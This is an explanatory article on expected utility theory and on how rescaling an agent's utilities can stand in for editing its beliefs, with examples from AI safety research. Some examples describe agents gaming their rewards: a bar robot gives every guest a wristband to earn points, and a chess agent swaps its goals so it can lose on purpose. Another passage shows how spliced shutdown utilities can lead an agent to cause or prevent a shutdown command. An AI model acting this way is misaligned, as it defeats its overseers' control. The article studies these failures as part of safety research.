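# Rescaling utilities and probabilities to change what an agent has an incentive to do

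## Expected utility and the scale of a utility function

Expected utility theory gives a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to rate each available act by the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and take the act with the highest rating. Philosophers mostly treat the rule as a standard of rational choice, while economists often treat it as a description of how people do choose. AI safety researchers also use it to model artificial agents, whose values a designer could in principle write down and adjust.

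A designer might want an agent to disregard some possibility, or to be indifferent to being switched off. One way to attempt this is to multiply or shift the agent's utilities for some outcomes and leave the rest unchanged. Expected utility depends on each outcome's utility and probability only as a product, so changing the utilities can affect the agent's choices in the same way as changing its beliefs. Whether this has the effect the designer wants depends on what the numbers in a utility function mean.

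### Worlds, probabilities and utilities

A possible world is a complete way things could turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea by widening the view from a woman at her desk to her house, her city and beyond, until it includes everything. All of that together is the actual world, and the other possible worlds are the other ways everything could have gone. In practice, a decision problem groups together worlds that differ only in ways the agent does not care about. An event, such as rain tomorrow, is the set of worlds in which it happens. The agent gives each world a probability, usually a measure of its confidence, and the probabilities sum to 1.

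A utility function gives each world or outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Utility differs from money: Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not. Most decision theorists today also distinguish it from pleasure and take it as a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for. The expected utility of an act A is

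EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes the umbrella.

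Suppose her utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The order of the three outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she leaves it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine a risky choice. The utilities must also represent how much better one outcome is than another.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

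Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring these distances with gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is then 0.75 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam's is 1 and Cardiff's is 5. Each utility in the second set is four times the corresponding one in the first, plus one, and both sets represent her preferences equally well.

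The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes this general. It concerns an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any option that ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
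- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.

For such an agent, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) present a formalised proof in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* and note that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

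The utility function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying the whole function by a positive number and adding a constant. (Some writers call this a positive linear transformation.) The proof by Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, relies on the same sort of lottery as the traveller's. Suppose that U and V both represent an agent's preferences, that x is better than y, and that z lies between them. The agent is indifferent between z and some lottery that gives x with probability λ and y otherwise. Both functions have to respect that indifference, so both place z the same fraction of the way from y to x:

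λ = (U(z) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) = (V(z) − V(y)) / (V(x) − V(y)).

Solving for V(z) gives V(z) = αU(z) + β, where α = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)). This α is positive because U and V are both higher at x than at y. A similar argument covers outcomes better than x or worse than y. For the traveller, α is (5 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 4 and β is 1, as found above.

### An agent with two actions

Consider an agent that must choose between actions A and B. An event X has probability 0.2, and neither action affects it.

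| | X happens (0.2) | X does not happen (0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Action B | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

The agent picks B. Doubling every utility in the table changes the expected utilities to 4 and 6.4, and adding 100 to every utility instead changes them to 102 and 103.2. The agent still picks B in both cases. In general, replacing U with aU + b changes each action's expected utility from EU to a · EU + b. The added constant is b for every action because the probabilities sum to 1. The gap between B and A is therefore multiplied by a, and it keeps its sign as long as a is positive.

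The transformation also preserves the agent's choices at other probabilities. If p is the probability of X, the two actions have equal expected utility when 10p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 2/7, or about 0.29. The agent picks B when p is lower than this and A when it is higher. Doubling the original utilities changes the equation to 20p = 8(1 − p), and adding 100 to them changes it to 100 + 10p = 100 + 4(1 − p). The solution is 2/7 in both cases.

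So the 10 in the table has meaning only relative to the other entries. It could be 20 or 110 if the other entries changed to match, and a utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is neutral. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, utilities also can't be compared between agents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two travellers rank every holiday and every lottery over holidays the same way, but Cardiff is a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other.

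### Joining two utility functions

The arbitrary scale is harmless as long as one utility function governs all of an agent's choices in all possible worlds, but not when somebody combines two functions.

Suppose the traveller goes on holiday with a friend whose utilities are 1 for Amsterdam, 0.5 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff, and the two agree to visit the city with the highest total. If the traveller uses her first set of numbers, the totals are 1 for Amsterdam, 1.25 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, and they go to Bangkok. If she uses her second set, which represents the same preferences, the totals are 2, 4.5 and 5, and they go to Cardiff.

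An agent that is unsure of its own goal faces the same difficulty. In *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) consider an agent that does not know whether it should maximise paperclips or staples. It weights each candidate utility function by the probability that it is the right one, and maximises the weighted sum. Halving one of the functions does not change the preferences it represents, but the agent now gives those preferences less weight. A designer can remove the ambiguity with a normalisation, a rule that fixes the scale, for example by setting each function's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. The designer then has to justify that rule over others that would give different weights.

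In a sum like the travellers', only the multiplying factor matters. The extra 1 in the traveller's second set went to all three cities, so it could not favour any of them. Additive constants matter when a designer splices two functions, using one in the worlds where some event happens and the other in the remaining worlds. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) met this problem in *Corrigibility* when they tried to join a utility function for ordinary work to one for shutting down on command. Any pair of numbers that scores shutting down above carrying on represents the same preference, but once the functions are spliced, too high a score for shutting down gives the agent a reason to bring the command about, and too low a score gives it a reason to prevent the command.

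### Rescaling, offsets and caps

When a designer changes an agent's utilities in only some worlds, the new utility function uses the original in some worlds and an altered copy in the others. Most designs in the literature rescale the utilities or add an offset, and some cap them instead. A shop's pay scheme can illustrate all of these designs, with pay standing in for utility.

Rescaling here means multiplying the utilities in only some worlds by a factor. For example, if a shop pays its staff double commission on rainy days, the difference in commission between a good sales day and a bad one is twice as large when it rains. In the two-action example, doubling the utilities in the X-worlds raises A's payoff there from 10 to 20 and leaves B's at 0. The expected utilities are then 4 for A and 3.2 for B, so the agent switches to A.

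An offset is a constant added to the utilities of only some worlds, like a flat bonus of £20 on every rainy day. The bonus is the same however well the staff sell, so it gives them no reason to sell differently. Likewise, an offset of 100 in the X-worlds raises A's expected utility to 22 and B's to 23.2, so B still leads by 1.2.

Capping a utility function replaces every value above some ceiling with the ceiling, as when a shop pays at most £200 of commission a day. Suppose the agent also has an action D, which yields 50 if X happens and 0 otherwise. D has an expected utility of 10, so the agent prefers it to B. Under a cap of 10, the payoff of 50 becomes 10, D's expected utility falls to 2, and the agent prefers B again. No positive affine transformation could have this effect, because it would scale all differences in utility by the same factor, whereas the cap removes the difference between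 50 and 10 and leaves the difference between 4 and 0 unchanged.

Capping utilities is appealing when an enormous payoff would otherwise decide a choice despite its tiny probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value among the four main challenges to expected utility theory. But the effect of a cap depends on the scale of the utility function. If we first halve all the agent's utilities, which changes none of its preferences, and then apply the same cap of 10, D's payoff falls from 25 to 10. The agent now picks D, because D has an expected utility of 2 and B only 1.6.

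### Riggable and unriggable events

The offset in the X-worlds did not affect the agent's choice because the agent could not influence X. Suppose the agent has one more action, C, with the same payoffs as B but with the side effect of raising the probability of X from 0.2 to 0.5. Under the original utilities, C is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the agent does not choose it. With the offset of 100, C is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 4 = 52, against 23.2 for B, so the agent now acts to make X more likely.

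Rescaling has the same weakness in a less obvious form, because the effect of multiplication depends on where the zero is. Suppose the designer adds 100 to all the original utilities and then doubles the values in the X-worlds. If the agent has only A and B, A still beats B by 0.8, just as it did with doubling alone. If C is also available, doubling alone gives A 4 and C 2, so the agent prefers A, but adding 100 first gives A 124 and C 152, so it prefers C. The post *Utility vs Probability* states that if the agent cannot affect X, any zero will do, since only the differences between the options matter, but if it can affect X, moving the zero amounts to adding an offset.

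*Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* shows how people can make this mistake by accident. Somebody values vanilla ice cream at 3 and chocolate at 8, so they prefer a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4, to a certain vanilla, worth 3. Adding 4 to both flavours seems to reverse the preference, since the gamble is now worth 6 and the vanilla 7. Commenters pointed out that the gamble's other outcome, no ice cream, should also have risen from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth 8, and the person still prefers it. The faulty version added an offset only to worlds with ice cream, which mattered because the person's choice affects how likely they are to get ice cream.

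Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) define the distinction formally in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after any history of observations and actions. An event is unriggable if, from any history onwards, its expected probability is the same under every policy, and riggable otherwise. The agent may still learn about an unriggable event, as a person learns about tomorrow's rain from a forecast, but no policy makes the event more or less likely on average.

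They illustrate a riggable event with a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it is supposed to give wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. Humans also check 1% of guests, and the robot loses a point for each wristband they find it assigned wrongly. Looks are right two thirds of the time, so giving a wristband to a young-looking guest loses the robot less than 0.007 points on average and lets it earn a full point by serving that guest a drink. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband. Whether a guest has a wristband is riggable because the robot decides it, unlike the guest's age, which is unriggable.

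*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies the same terms to how an agent learns its goal. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the answer. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks.

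An agent can sometimes still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the opposing side to win. The process meets the definition of unriggable because the chance that the agent's goal is a White victory is one half whether it swaps or not. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, "uninfluenceable", for processes in which the environment alone determines the goal and the agent can only find out what it is.

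## When changing utilities does the work of changing probabilities

In the two-action example, doubling the utilities in the X-worlds made the agent switch from B to A. Raising the probability of X above 2/7 would also have made it switch. Stuart Armstrong showed in *Utility vs Probability* (2015) that if an agent cannot influence an event, doubling its utilities in the worlds where the event happens leads to the same choices as doubling the odds of the event.

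Armstrong wanted an agent to act as if some event were more or less likely than it really is. He thought giving the agent a false belief would be dangerous, partly because the belief might not last, so he looked for a change to the agent's utilities that would have the same effect.

### Doubling the odds of an event

The odds of X are the ratio P(X) : P(¬X), where ¬X means that X does not happen. If neither action affects X, the expected utility of A splits into two parts:

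EU(A) = P(X) · u(A|X) + P(¬X) · u(A|¬X).

Here u(A|X) is the utility the agent expects from A in the worlds where X happens. B's expected utility splits in the same way, so A's lead over B is

EU(A) − EU(B) = P(X) · [u(A|X) − u(B|X)] + P(¬X) · [u(A|¬X) − u(B|¬X)].

Suppose the designer doubles the odds of X. The numbers 2P(X) and P(¬X) no longer sum to 1, so the designer divides both by their total, Ω = 2P(X) + P(¬X). A's lead becomes

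(2P(X) · [u(A|X) − u(B|X)] + P(¬X) · [u(A|¬X) − u(B|¬X)]) / Ω.

Now suppose the designer leaves the probabilities alone and doubles the utilities in the X-worlds. The first square bracket doubles and the second stays the same, so A's lead is

2P(X) · [u(A|X) − u(B|X)] + P(¬X) · [u(A|¬X) − u(B|¬X)].

This is the previous expression without the division by Ω. Since Ω is positive and does not depend on the action, A ranks first in one case exactly when it ranks first in the other.

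In the two-action example, doubling the utilities in the X-worlds gave A an expected utility of 4 and B 3.2. Doubling the odds of X instead, from 1:4 to 1:2, raises its probability to 1/3. With the original payoffs of 10 and 4, A is then worth 10/3 (about 3.33) and B 8/3 (about 2.67). These are 4 and 3.2 divided by Ω = 1.2, and the agent picks A either way.

Other factors work in the same way. If the designer multiplies the utilities in the X-worlds by a positive number k, the agent behaves as if the probability of X were

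kP(X) / (kP(X) + P(¬X)).

This is the effective probability of X. To make the agent act as if X had an even chance, the designer would set k to 4. Halving the utilities in the other worlds has the same effect as doubling them in the X-worlds, because one of the resulting functions is twice the other. A reader of Armstrong's post suspected that the method would fail with more than two actions, but Armstrong replied that the number of actions doesn't matter because the new utility function doesn't refer to them.

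The equivalence also holds after the agent learns something new. Suppose it makes an observation that is four times as likely if X will happen as if it won't. Its true odds on X rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the doubled utilities make it act as if they were 2:1. An agent that started with doubled odds of 1:2 also ends up at 2:1.

For this to work, the designer has to double the probability of every world in which X happens. Suppose X is a particular toss of a coin landing heads, and the agent knows the coin is fair. Doubling the probability of every world with heads and renormalising gives heads an effective probability of 2/3, however many earlier tosses the agent has seen. The designer could also reach 2/3 by making the agent suspect that the coin is biased, but then a long run of earlier tosses would move the agent's probability back towards 1/2.

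### When the agent can influence the event

The proof requires Ω to be the same for every action, so it fails if some action changes the probability of X. The choice of zero point then acts as an offset, as in the earlier example of action C. If a designer puts the zero at z on the original scale, doubling changes the utility of an outcome in an X-world from u to 2u − z, so the offset is −z.

The agent may seek or avoid X, depending on z. Suppose it can choose A, B, C or a new action, F. C is B with the side effect of raising the probability of X to 0.5, while F yields 2 and prevents X. The table gives the expected utility of each action under the original utilities and after doubling them from three different zero points.

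| | P(X) | Original | Zero at −20 | Zero at 0 | Zero at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 2 | −8 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A beats B by 0.8 wherever the zero is. But if the zero is at −20, the agent chooses C, which makes X more likely. If the zero is at 20, it chooses F, which prevents X. It chooses A only if the zero is between about −6.7 and 10. The designer has no reason based on the original preferences to put the zero in that range, because moving the zero doesn't change those preferences.

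Doubling the odds does not have this problem. The odds of X under C go from 1:1 to 2:1, so C is worth 4/3, while F is still worth 2 because X remains impossible. A is worth 3.33, as before, and the agent chooses it wherever the zero of the utility scale is set. The difference comes from Ω, which is 1.2 for A and B, 1.5 for C and 1 for F. Doubling the odds divides each action's value by its own Ω, so a constant added to the original utilities adds the same amount to every action. Rescaling the utilities omits this division. A commenter on Armstrong's follow-up post, *Utility, probability and false beliefs*, objected that the omission gives the agent an incentive to distort X.

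Armstrong's own remedy is to add a constant to the utility of the X-worlds so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not X happens. In *Utility vs Probability*, he points out two complications that designs for utility indifference have to deal with. The right constant depends on the agent's own expectations, so the designer cannot work it out from the utility function alone. The constant can also stop being right before X is settled. Suppose X is a coin landing heads, and the agent is indifferent between heads and tails. If someone the agent dislikes then bets on the coin, the agent will want that person to lose.

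### State-dependent utility

Economists and statisticians knew long before Armstrong that utilities and probabilities can substitute for each other. They encountered the problem when trying to infer what people believe from what they choose. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's confidence in an event by the bets they would accept on it. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave conditions on preferences under which a person maximises expected utility with a unique probability for each event.

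The uniqueness depends on an assumption that a prize has the same utility whichever event delivers it. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that without this assumption almost any probabilities will fit. Let p(s) be the probability of each state of the world s, and f(s) the prize that an act f gives in that state. Take any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero. Then

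Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)).

The right-hand side is the expected utility of f for an agent with probabilities q whose utility in each state s is p(s)/q(s) times the original. Every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so we can't infer from an agent's choices which description is correct, only the product of probability and utility in each state. Armstrong's result is the special case in which p(s)/q(s) has one value in all the X-worlds and another in the rest.

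Suppose a person is indifferent between winning a prize if an event E happens and winning the same prize if it does not. They may give E a probability of 1/2, which is the natural conclusion, or they may give it a probability of 1/3 and value every prize twice as much if E happens.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated this in 1990 with currencies. To adapt their example, suppose a pound will be worth $1 if E happens and $0.50 if it does not. A bettor is indifferent between £1 if E happens and £1 if it does not. In dollars, the same bettor is indifferent between $1 if E happens and $0.50 if it does not. An observer who assumes that a pound is equally valuable to the bettor in both cases will infer that the bettor gives E a probability of 1/2, while one who assumes this of the dollar will infer 1/3.

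Traders use the equivalence deliberately. A commenter on another post about probability and utility gives the example of risk-neutral probabilities in finance, which combine the chance of an event with the value of money if it happens. If a recession has a probability of 0.2, and an investor values money twice as much in a recession as outside one, they should pay about 33p rather than 20p for a contract that pays £1 if there is a recession (ignoring interest), as if the recession had a probability of 1/3.

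In a passage that Baccelli quotes, Edi Karni describes state-independent utility as a convention that Savage's axioms do not imply. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that preferences do not determine a unique set of probabilities when utilities depend on the event, but they give an economic argument for selecting one set.

A reader of Armstrong's original post asked whether reweighting would let people redescribe anyone with different values as sharing the "correct" values but holding false beliefs. Armstrong answered that this would be hard for complicated values. Multiplying a world's utilities by a positive factor cannot reverse a preference within that world, so reweighting cannot redescribe an agent that wants more paperclips in every world as one that wants fewer but holds false beliefs.

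Jacques Drèze argued in 1961 that an observer can identify a person's probability for an event only if the person can influence it. This seems paradoxical, but it follows from the failure of the equivalence for riggable events. Consider an observer who knows that an agent's choices fit a probability for X of 0.2 under B and 0.5 under C. A rival description multiplies the probability of X by some factor a and the probability of ¬X by b, and divides the utilities by the same factors to compensate. The new probabilities must still sum to 1 under each action:

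- Under B, 0.2a + 0.8b = 1.
- Under C, 0.5a + 0.5b = 1.

With B alone, the observer could take a = 5/3 and b = 5/6, which gives the probability of 1/3 from the two-action example. Those factors give a total of 1.25 under C. Only a = b = 1 satisfies both equations, which rules out the rival description.

Baccelli proves a general version, in which the probabilities are unique if the agent's actions can shift them in enough independent ways. The proof assumes that influencing events does not itself reduce the agent's utility and that the factors applied to utilities are the same for every act. Baccelli also disputes Drèze's claim that influence is necessary. Some agents consider several probability distributions and judge each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility, rather than maximising expected utility under a single distribution. The probabilities used then vary with the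 act even though the agent doesn't influence events, and they can be unique for the same algebraic reason. For an agent that maximises expected utility and cannot influence events, the probabilities remain ambiguous.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and theorems by the mathematician Ethan Bolker offer an alternative to Savage's framework. Savage keeps acts, states and consequences separate, and requires an agent to have preferences over every assignment of consequences to states. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* gives the example of an act that would bring nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. An agent would have to rank this act even if it thought the act physically absurd. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent ranks only propositions that it regards as possible, including propositions about its own actions,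 such as "I take the left path".

Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which is the utility the agent expects if A is true. *Probability is real and value is complex*, by Abram Demski, explains Scott Garrabrant's geometric way to see how the two can change together. Demski draws each proposition as an arrow with horizontal coordinate P(A) and vertical coordinate P(A) · V(A), so its slope is V(A). If two propositions cannot both be true, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows.

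The agent's preferences depend only on which slopes are steeper. A linear transformation of the plane can keep the slopes in order while changing both coordinates, and the resulting formulas are

P′(A) = P(A) · (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d).

The formula for V′ is a fractional linear map, which means a ratio of two linear expressions. Three conditions apply:

- ad − bc > 0, so that more desirable propositions stay more desirable.
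- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition the agent considers possible, so that the new probabilities are positive.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is true in every world, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

The map leaves the probabilities unchanged only when c is 0. In that case, d must be 1, and the map is an ordinary positive affine transformation.

In Demski's example, an agent chooses between two paths, and two worlds are equally probable. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. Before deciding, the agent gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25. Demski rotates the arrows by 30 degrees, but a simpler map, with a = 1, b = 0, c = −1/2 and d = 1, produces the same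 kind of result.

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The left path originally had a desirability of 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Under the new description, they have about 0.29 and −0.22, so the agent still goes left. The map makes good combinations less probable and bad ones more probable, and adjusts the desirabilities to compensate.

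The rescaling also makes the agent's choice of path evidence about which world it is in. The two were originally independent, but the probability of Left World is now about 0.29 if the agent goes left and 0.67 if it goes right. A commenter objected that an action can't become correlated with a hidden fact in this way. Demski agreed that this was strange but maintained that it follows from the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Another commenter pointed out that if the agent knows its choice is independent of the world, that knowledge further constrains its probabilities. In this example, only maps with c = 0 satisfy the constraint.

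The probabilities are also settled if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cV(A) + d will then be negative for some proposition unless c is 0. A reply under *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions this as one way to obtain unique probabilities, and direct judgements about which of two propositions is more probable as another. Without such information, preferences do not settle even how propositions rank in probability. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a theorem that two probability functions on an infinite domain must be identical if they rank all propositions in the same order. Since the Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows different probability functions, it must also allow different rankings.

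The Jeffrey–Bolker map is less flexible for a designer than Armstrong's rescaling. The change in a world's probability depends on how desirable the world is, so the designer cannot use the map to single out an arbitrary event such as X. But the map preserves the agent's preferences among all propositions, including ones about actions that influence events, so it does not require anything to be unriggable.

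### Whether edited utilities are safer than edited beliefs

If the two methods produce the same behaviour, it isn't obvious why one should be safer. A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* raised this with Armstrong and asked for a case where the outcomes would differ. Armstrong first suggested that the danger arose when probabilities were close to zero. An agent that believes it is in an impossible world seemed to him more dangerous than one that believes it is in a world it can neither improve nor worsen. He also admitted that he had preferred to edit utilities because all the proposals he had heard for giving an agent false beliefs seemed to fail.

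The commenter still objected that if editing utilities avoided the failures of false beliefs, there should be an example where the two methods gave different results, and that without one, editing utilities at best obscured the problem. Armstrong then gave a more specific reason for editing utilities, which is that it leaves the agent's probabilities consistent. Changing the probability of X requires changing others too, such as the probability of X given some other event, or of X and that event together.

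But the designer can also keep everything consistent by doubling the probability of every X-world and then dividing all the probabilities by their new total. The agent makes the same change when it updates on an observation that is twice as likely if X is true as if X is false. Armstrong's concern therefore applies only to a designer who overwrites one probability without adjusting the related ones.

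Armstrong wrote *Utility, probability and false beliefs* after Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked him why he edited utilities rather than probabilities. The post compares three ways of making an agent act as if X had a different probability. All three produce the same behaviour if the probability of X is fixed, but not if the agent can learn something that changes it.

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it. One coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The designer wants the agent to favour heads by 2 to 1.

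- The designer can double the weight of every heads-world. This also raises the effective probability that the person picked the heads-favouring coin, from 0.5 to about 0.66, because that coin appears in most of the heads-worlds.
- The designer can hold the odds of heads at 2:1 whatever the agent learns. The agent then largely ignores moderate evidence about which coin the person picked, since it cannot accept what the evidence implies about the toss.
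- The designer can leave everything before the toss alone and treat either coin as favouring heads by 2 to 1. The agent then keeps an accurate probability for which coin the person picked and is wrong only about the toss and its consequences.

Armstrong assumes that an agent's goal is stable if the agent maximises expected utility for some probability distribution. An agent with fixed odds does not maximise expected utility for any distribution unless it treats X as certain or impossible. The agent with doubled weights does, and so does the agent that is wrong only about the toss, at least until the toss happens. Armstrong shows how to produce this last agent by changing the utilities. The designer divides the utility of each world by the probability that X would turn out as it does in that world, given everything that came before, and then multiplies by the desired weight. Unlike simple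 doubling, this requires the agent's probabilities.

For doubled weights, Armstrong concluded that the choice between editing utilities and editing probabilities was arguably a matter of taste. He still preferred accurate probabilities for three reasons, which he suggested but did not demonstrate: the agent might use its probabilities for induction, false ones might interfere with self-improvement, and an agent with accurate ones might be easier to correct.

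In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong describes an agent that assigns zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. Afterwards it would have dismissed the films as fakes and looked for a conspiracy. As every search failed, it would come to expect new evidence to point to an assassination too. It might eventually explain the evidence as a miracle that nobody could detect or repeat. Its predictions would then be almost the same as everyone else's, though it would still be wrong about the past. So a false belief that never changes need not damage an agent's forecasts forever, but it can do a great deal of damage before the agent adjusts.

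### Where the two methods come apart

The equivalence concerns the choices of an ideal agent that considers every possible world, updates correctly on evidence and keeps the same utility function. Real systems can differ from this ideal, and people may want to use an agent's beliefs for more than predicting its choices.

Most systems can't store a probability and a utility for every world, so they keep a smaller set of estimates. If someone changes one estimate without changing all the others that depend on it, the agent may update wrongly. Suppose an investor has a 20% chance of making £5 million from a venture, and utility is proportional to money. The investor prefers to think of this as a 50% chance of £2 million, which has the same expected value of £1 million. Good news then arrives that is four times as likely if the venture will succeed as if it will fail. The true chance of success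 rises to 50%, so the venture is worth £2.5 million. The investor's estimate rises to 80%, so the investor values the venture at only £1.6 million and will wrongly accept an offer of £2 million for it.

The mistake was to change only the value of the venture's prize. For an exact equivalence, the investor would have had to multiply the value of every sum of money by 0.4 if the venture succeeds and by 1.6 if it fails. The £2 million offer would then be worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 1.28 million on the new scale, and the investor would rightly refuse it.

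A false probability can also distort what an agent learns about other things. Suppose a designer fixes an agent's estimate of how often a machine breaks down at one day in three, when the true rate is one in five. After 100 days, the agent has recorded 20 breakdowns but expected about 33. Since it cannot revise the rate, it may conclude that its sensor misses two breakdowns in every five. An agent with edited utilities could give breakdowns extra weight in its decisions and still learn the true rate.

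The methods also differ if somebody edits the agent again. Suppose the designer replaces the utility function in the two-action example with a new one, under which A has utility 9 if X happens and B has utility 3 if X does not happen. An agent with the true probability of 0.2 values A at 1.8 and B at 2.4, so it picks B. An agent that still has the false probability of 1/3 values them at 3 and 2, so it picks A. An earlier edit to the utilities disappears with the old utility function, but an earlier edit to the beliefs carries over to the new utility function, for which it was not designed. Correcting the agent's beliefs has the reverse effect, because it removes a false probability but leaves a doubled utility in place.

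Finally, a person may want to know what the agent believes. If they can read its probability for X directly, they will find 0.2 after an edit to the utilities and 1/3 after an edit to the beliefs. Asking the agent is less reliable, because an answer is also an action. Suppose the agent states a probability r and loses (1 − r)² of utility if X happens and r² if it does not. Under the original utilities, its best answer is its true probability, 0.2. But if the designer's doubling also applies to this penalty, the agent minimises

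2 × 0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²,

and its best answer is 1/3. An agent with accurate beliefs would then give the same false answer as an agent with false ones. To get an honest report, the designer has to keep the reward for accuracy outside the edited utility function.

Experiments with language models suggest that implanted beliefs can last. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents that supported a false claim. One model, Qwen3-32B, still asserted after reasoning at length that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Models trained this way also kept their false beliefs when another model argued against them, while models given the false claim only in a prompt often abandoned it. The speaker in the talk *Deluding AIs* warns that a model might still reason its way out of a delusion, and that future models may be harder to delude.

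These results are evidence against the idea that a false belief must quickly collapse. They provide little evidence about rescaling utilities instead, since language models have no explicit utility function to rescale. The results also depend on whether we can tell what a model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one playing the role of believing it.

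## Making an agent ignore worlds in which an event happens

If a designer multiplies an agent's utilities by 0 in the worlds where an event happens, the event's effective probability becomes 0. The agent then acts as if the event could never happen, even if it believes the event is very likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief.

They illustrate this with bets on a coin. An agent that is certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair will do the same if it receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet cannot lower that reward.

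In the two-action example, A yields 10 if X happens, B yields 4 if X does not happen, and X has a probability of 0.2. To make the agent ignore the worlds where X does not happen, the designer can give every action the same utility there, say 7. A is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 and B is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the agent picks A. It would still pick A if the probability of X were one in a million, though A would then be worth only 0.00001 more than B.

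### Theorem 13

Let Z be the event that the agent should ignore. The designer replaces the agent's reward R with R′, which equals a constant c if Z happens and R otherwise.

An agent that is certain Z is impossible rules out every history in which Z happens and renormalises the rest. It values a policy π at

E[R | ¬Z, π],

which is the reward it expects from π if Z does not happen. An agent with accurate beliefs and the new reward values the same policy at

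c · P(Z) + P(¬Z) · E[R | ¬Z, π].

This is the previous expression multiplied by P(¬Z), plus c · P(Z). If no policy can affect the probability of Z, then P(¬Z) and c · P(Z) are the same for every policy, so the change is a positive affine transformation and the ranking of policies stays the same, whatever the value of c. An agent that maximises R′ therefore behaves like one that maximises R and acts as if Z were impossible (Armstrong and O'Rourke, Theorem 13).

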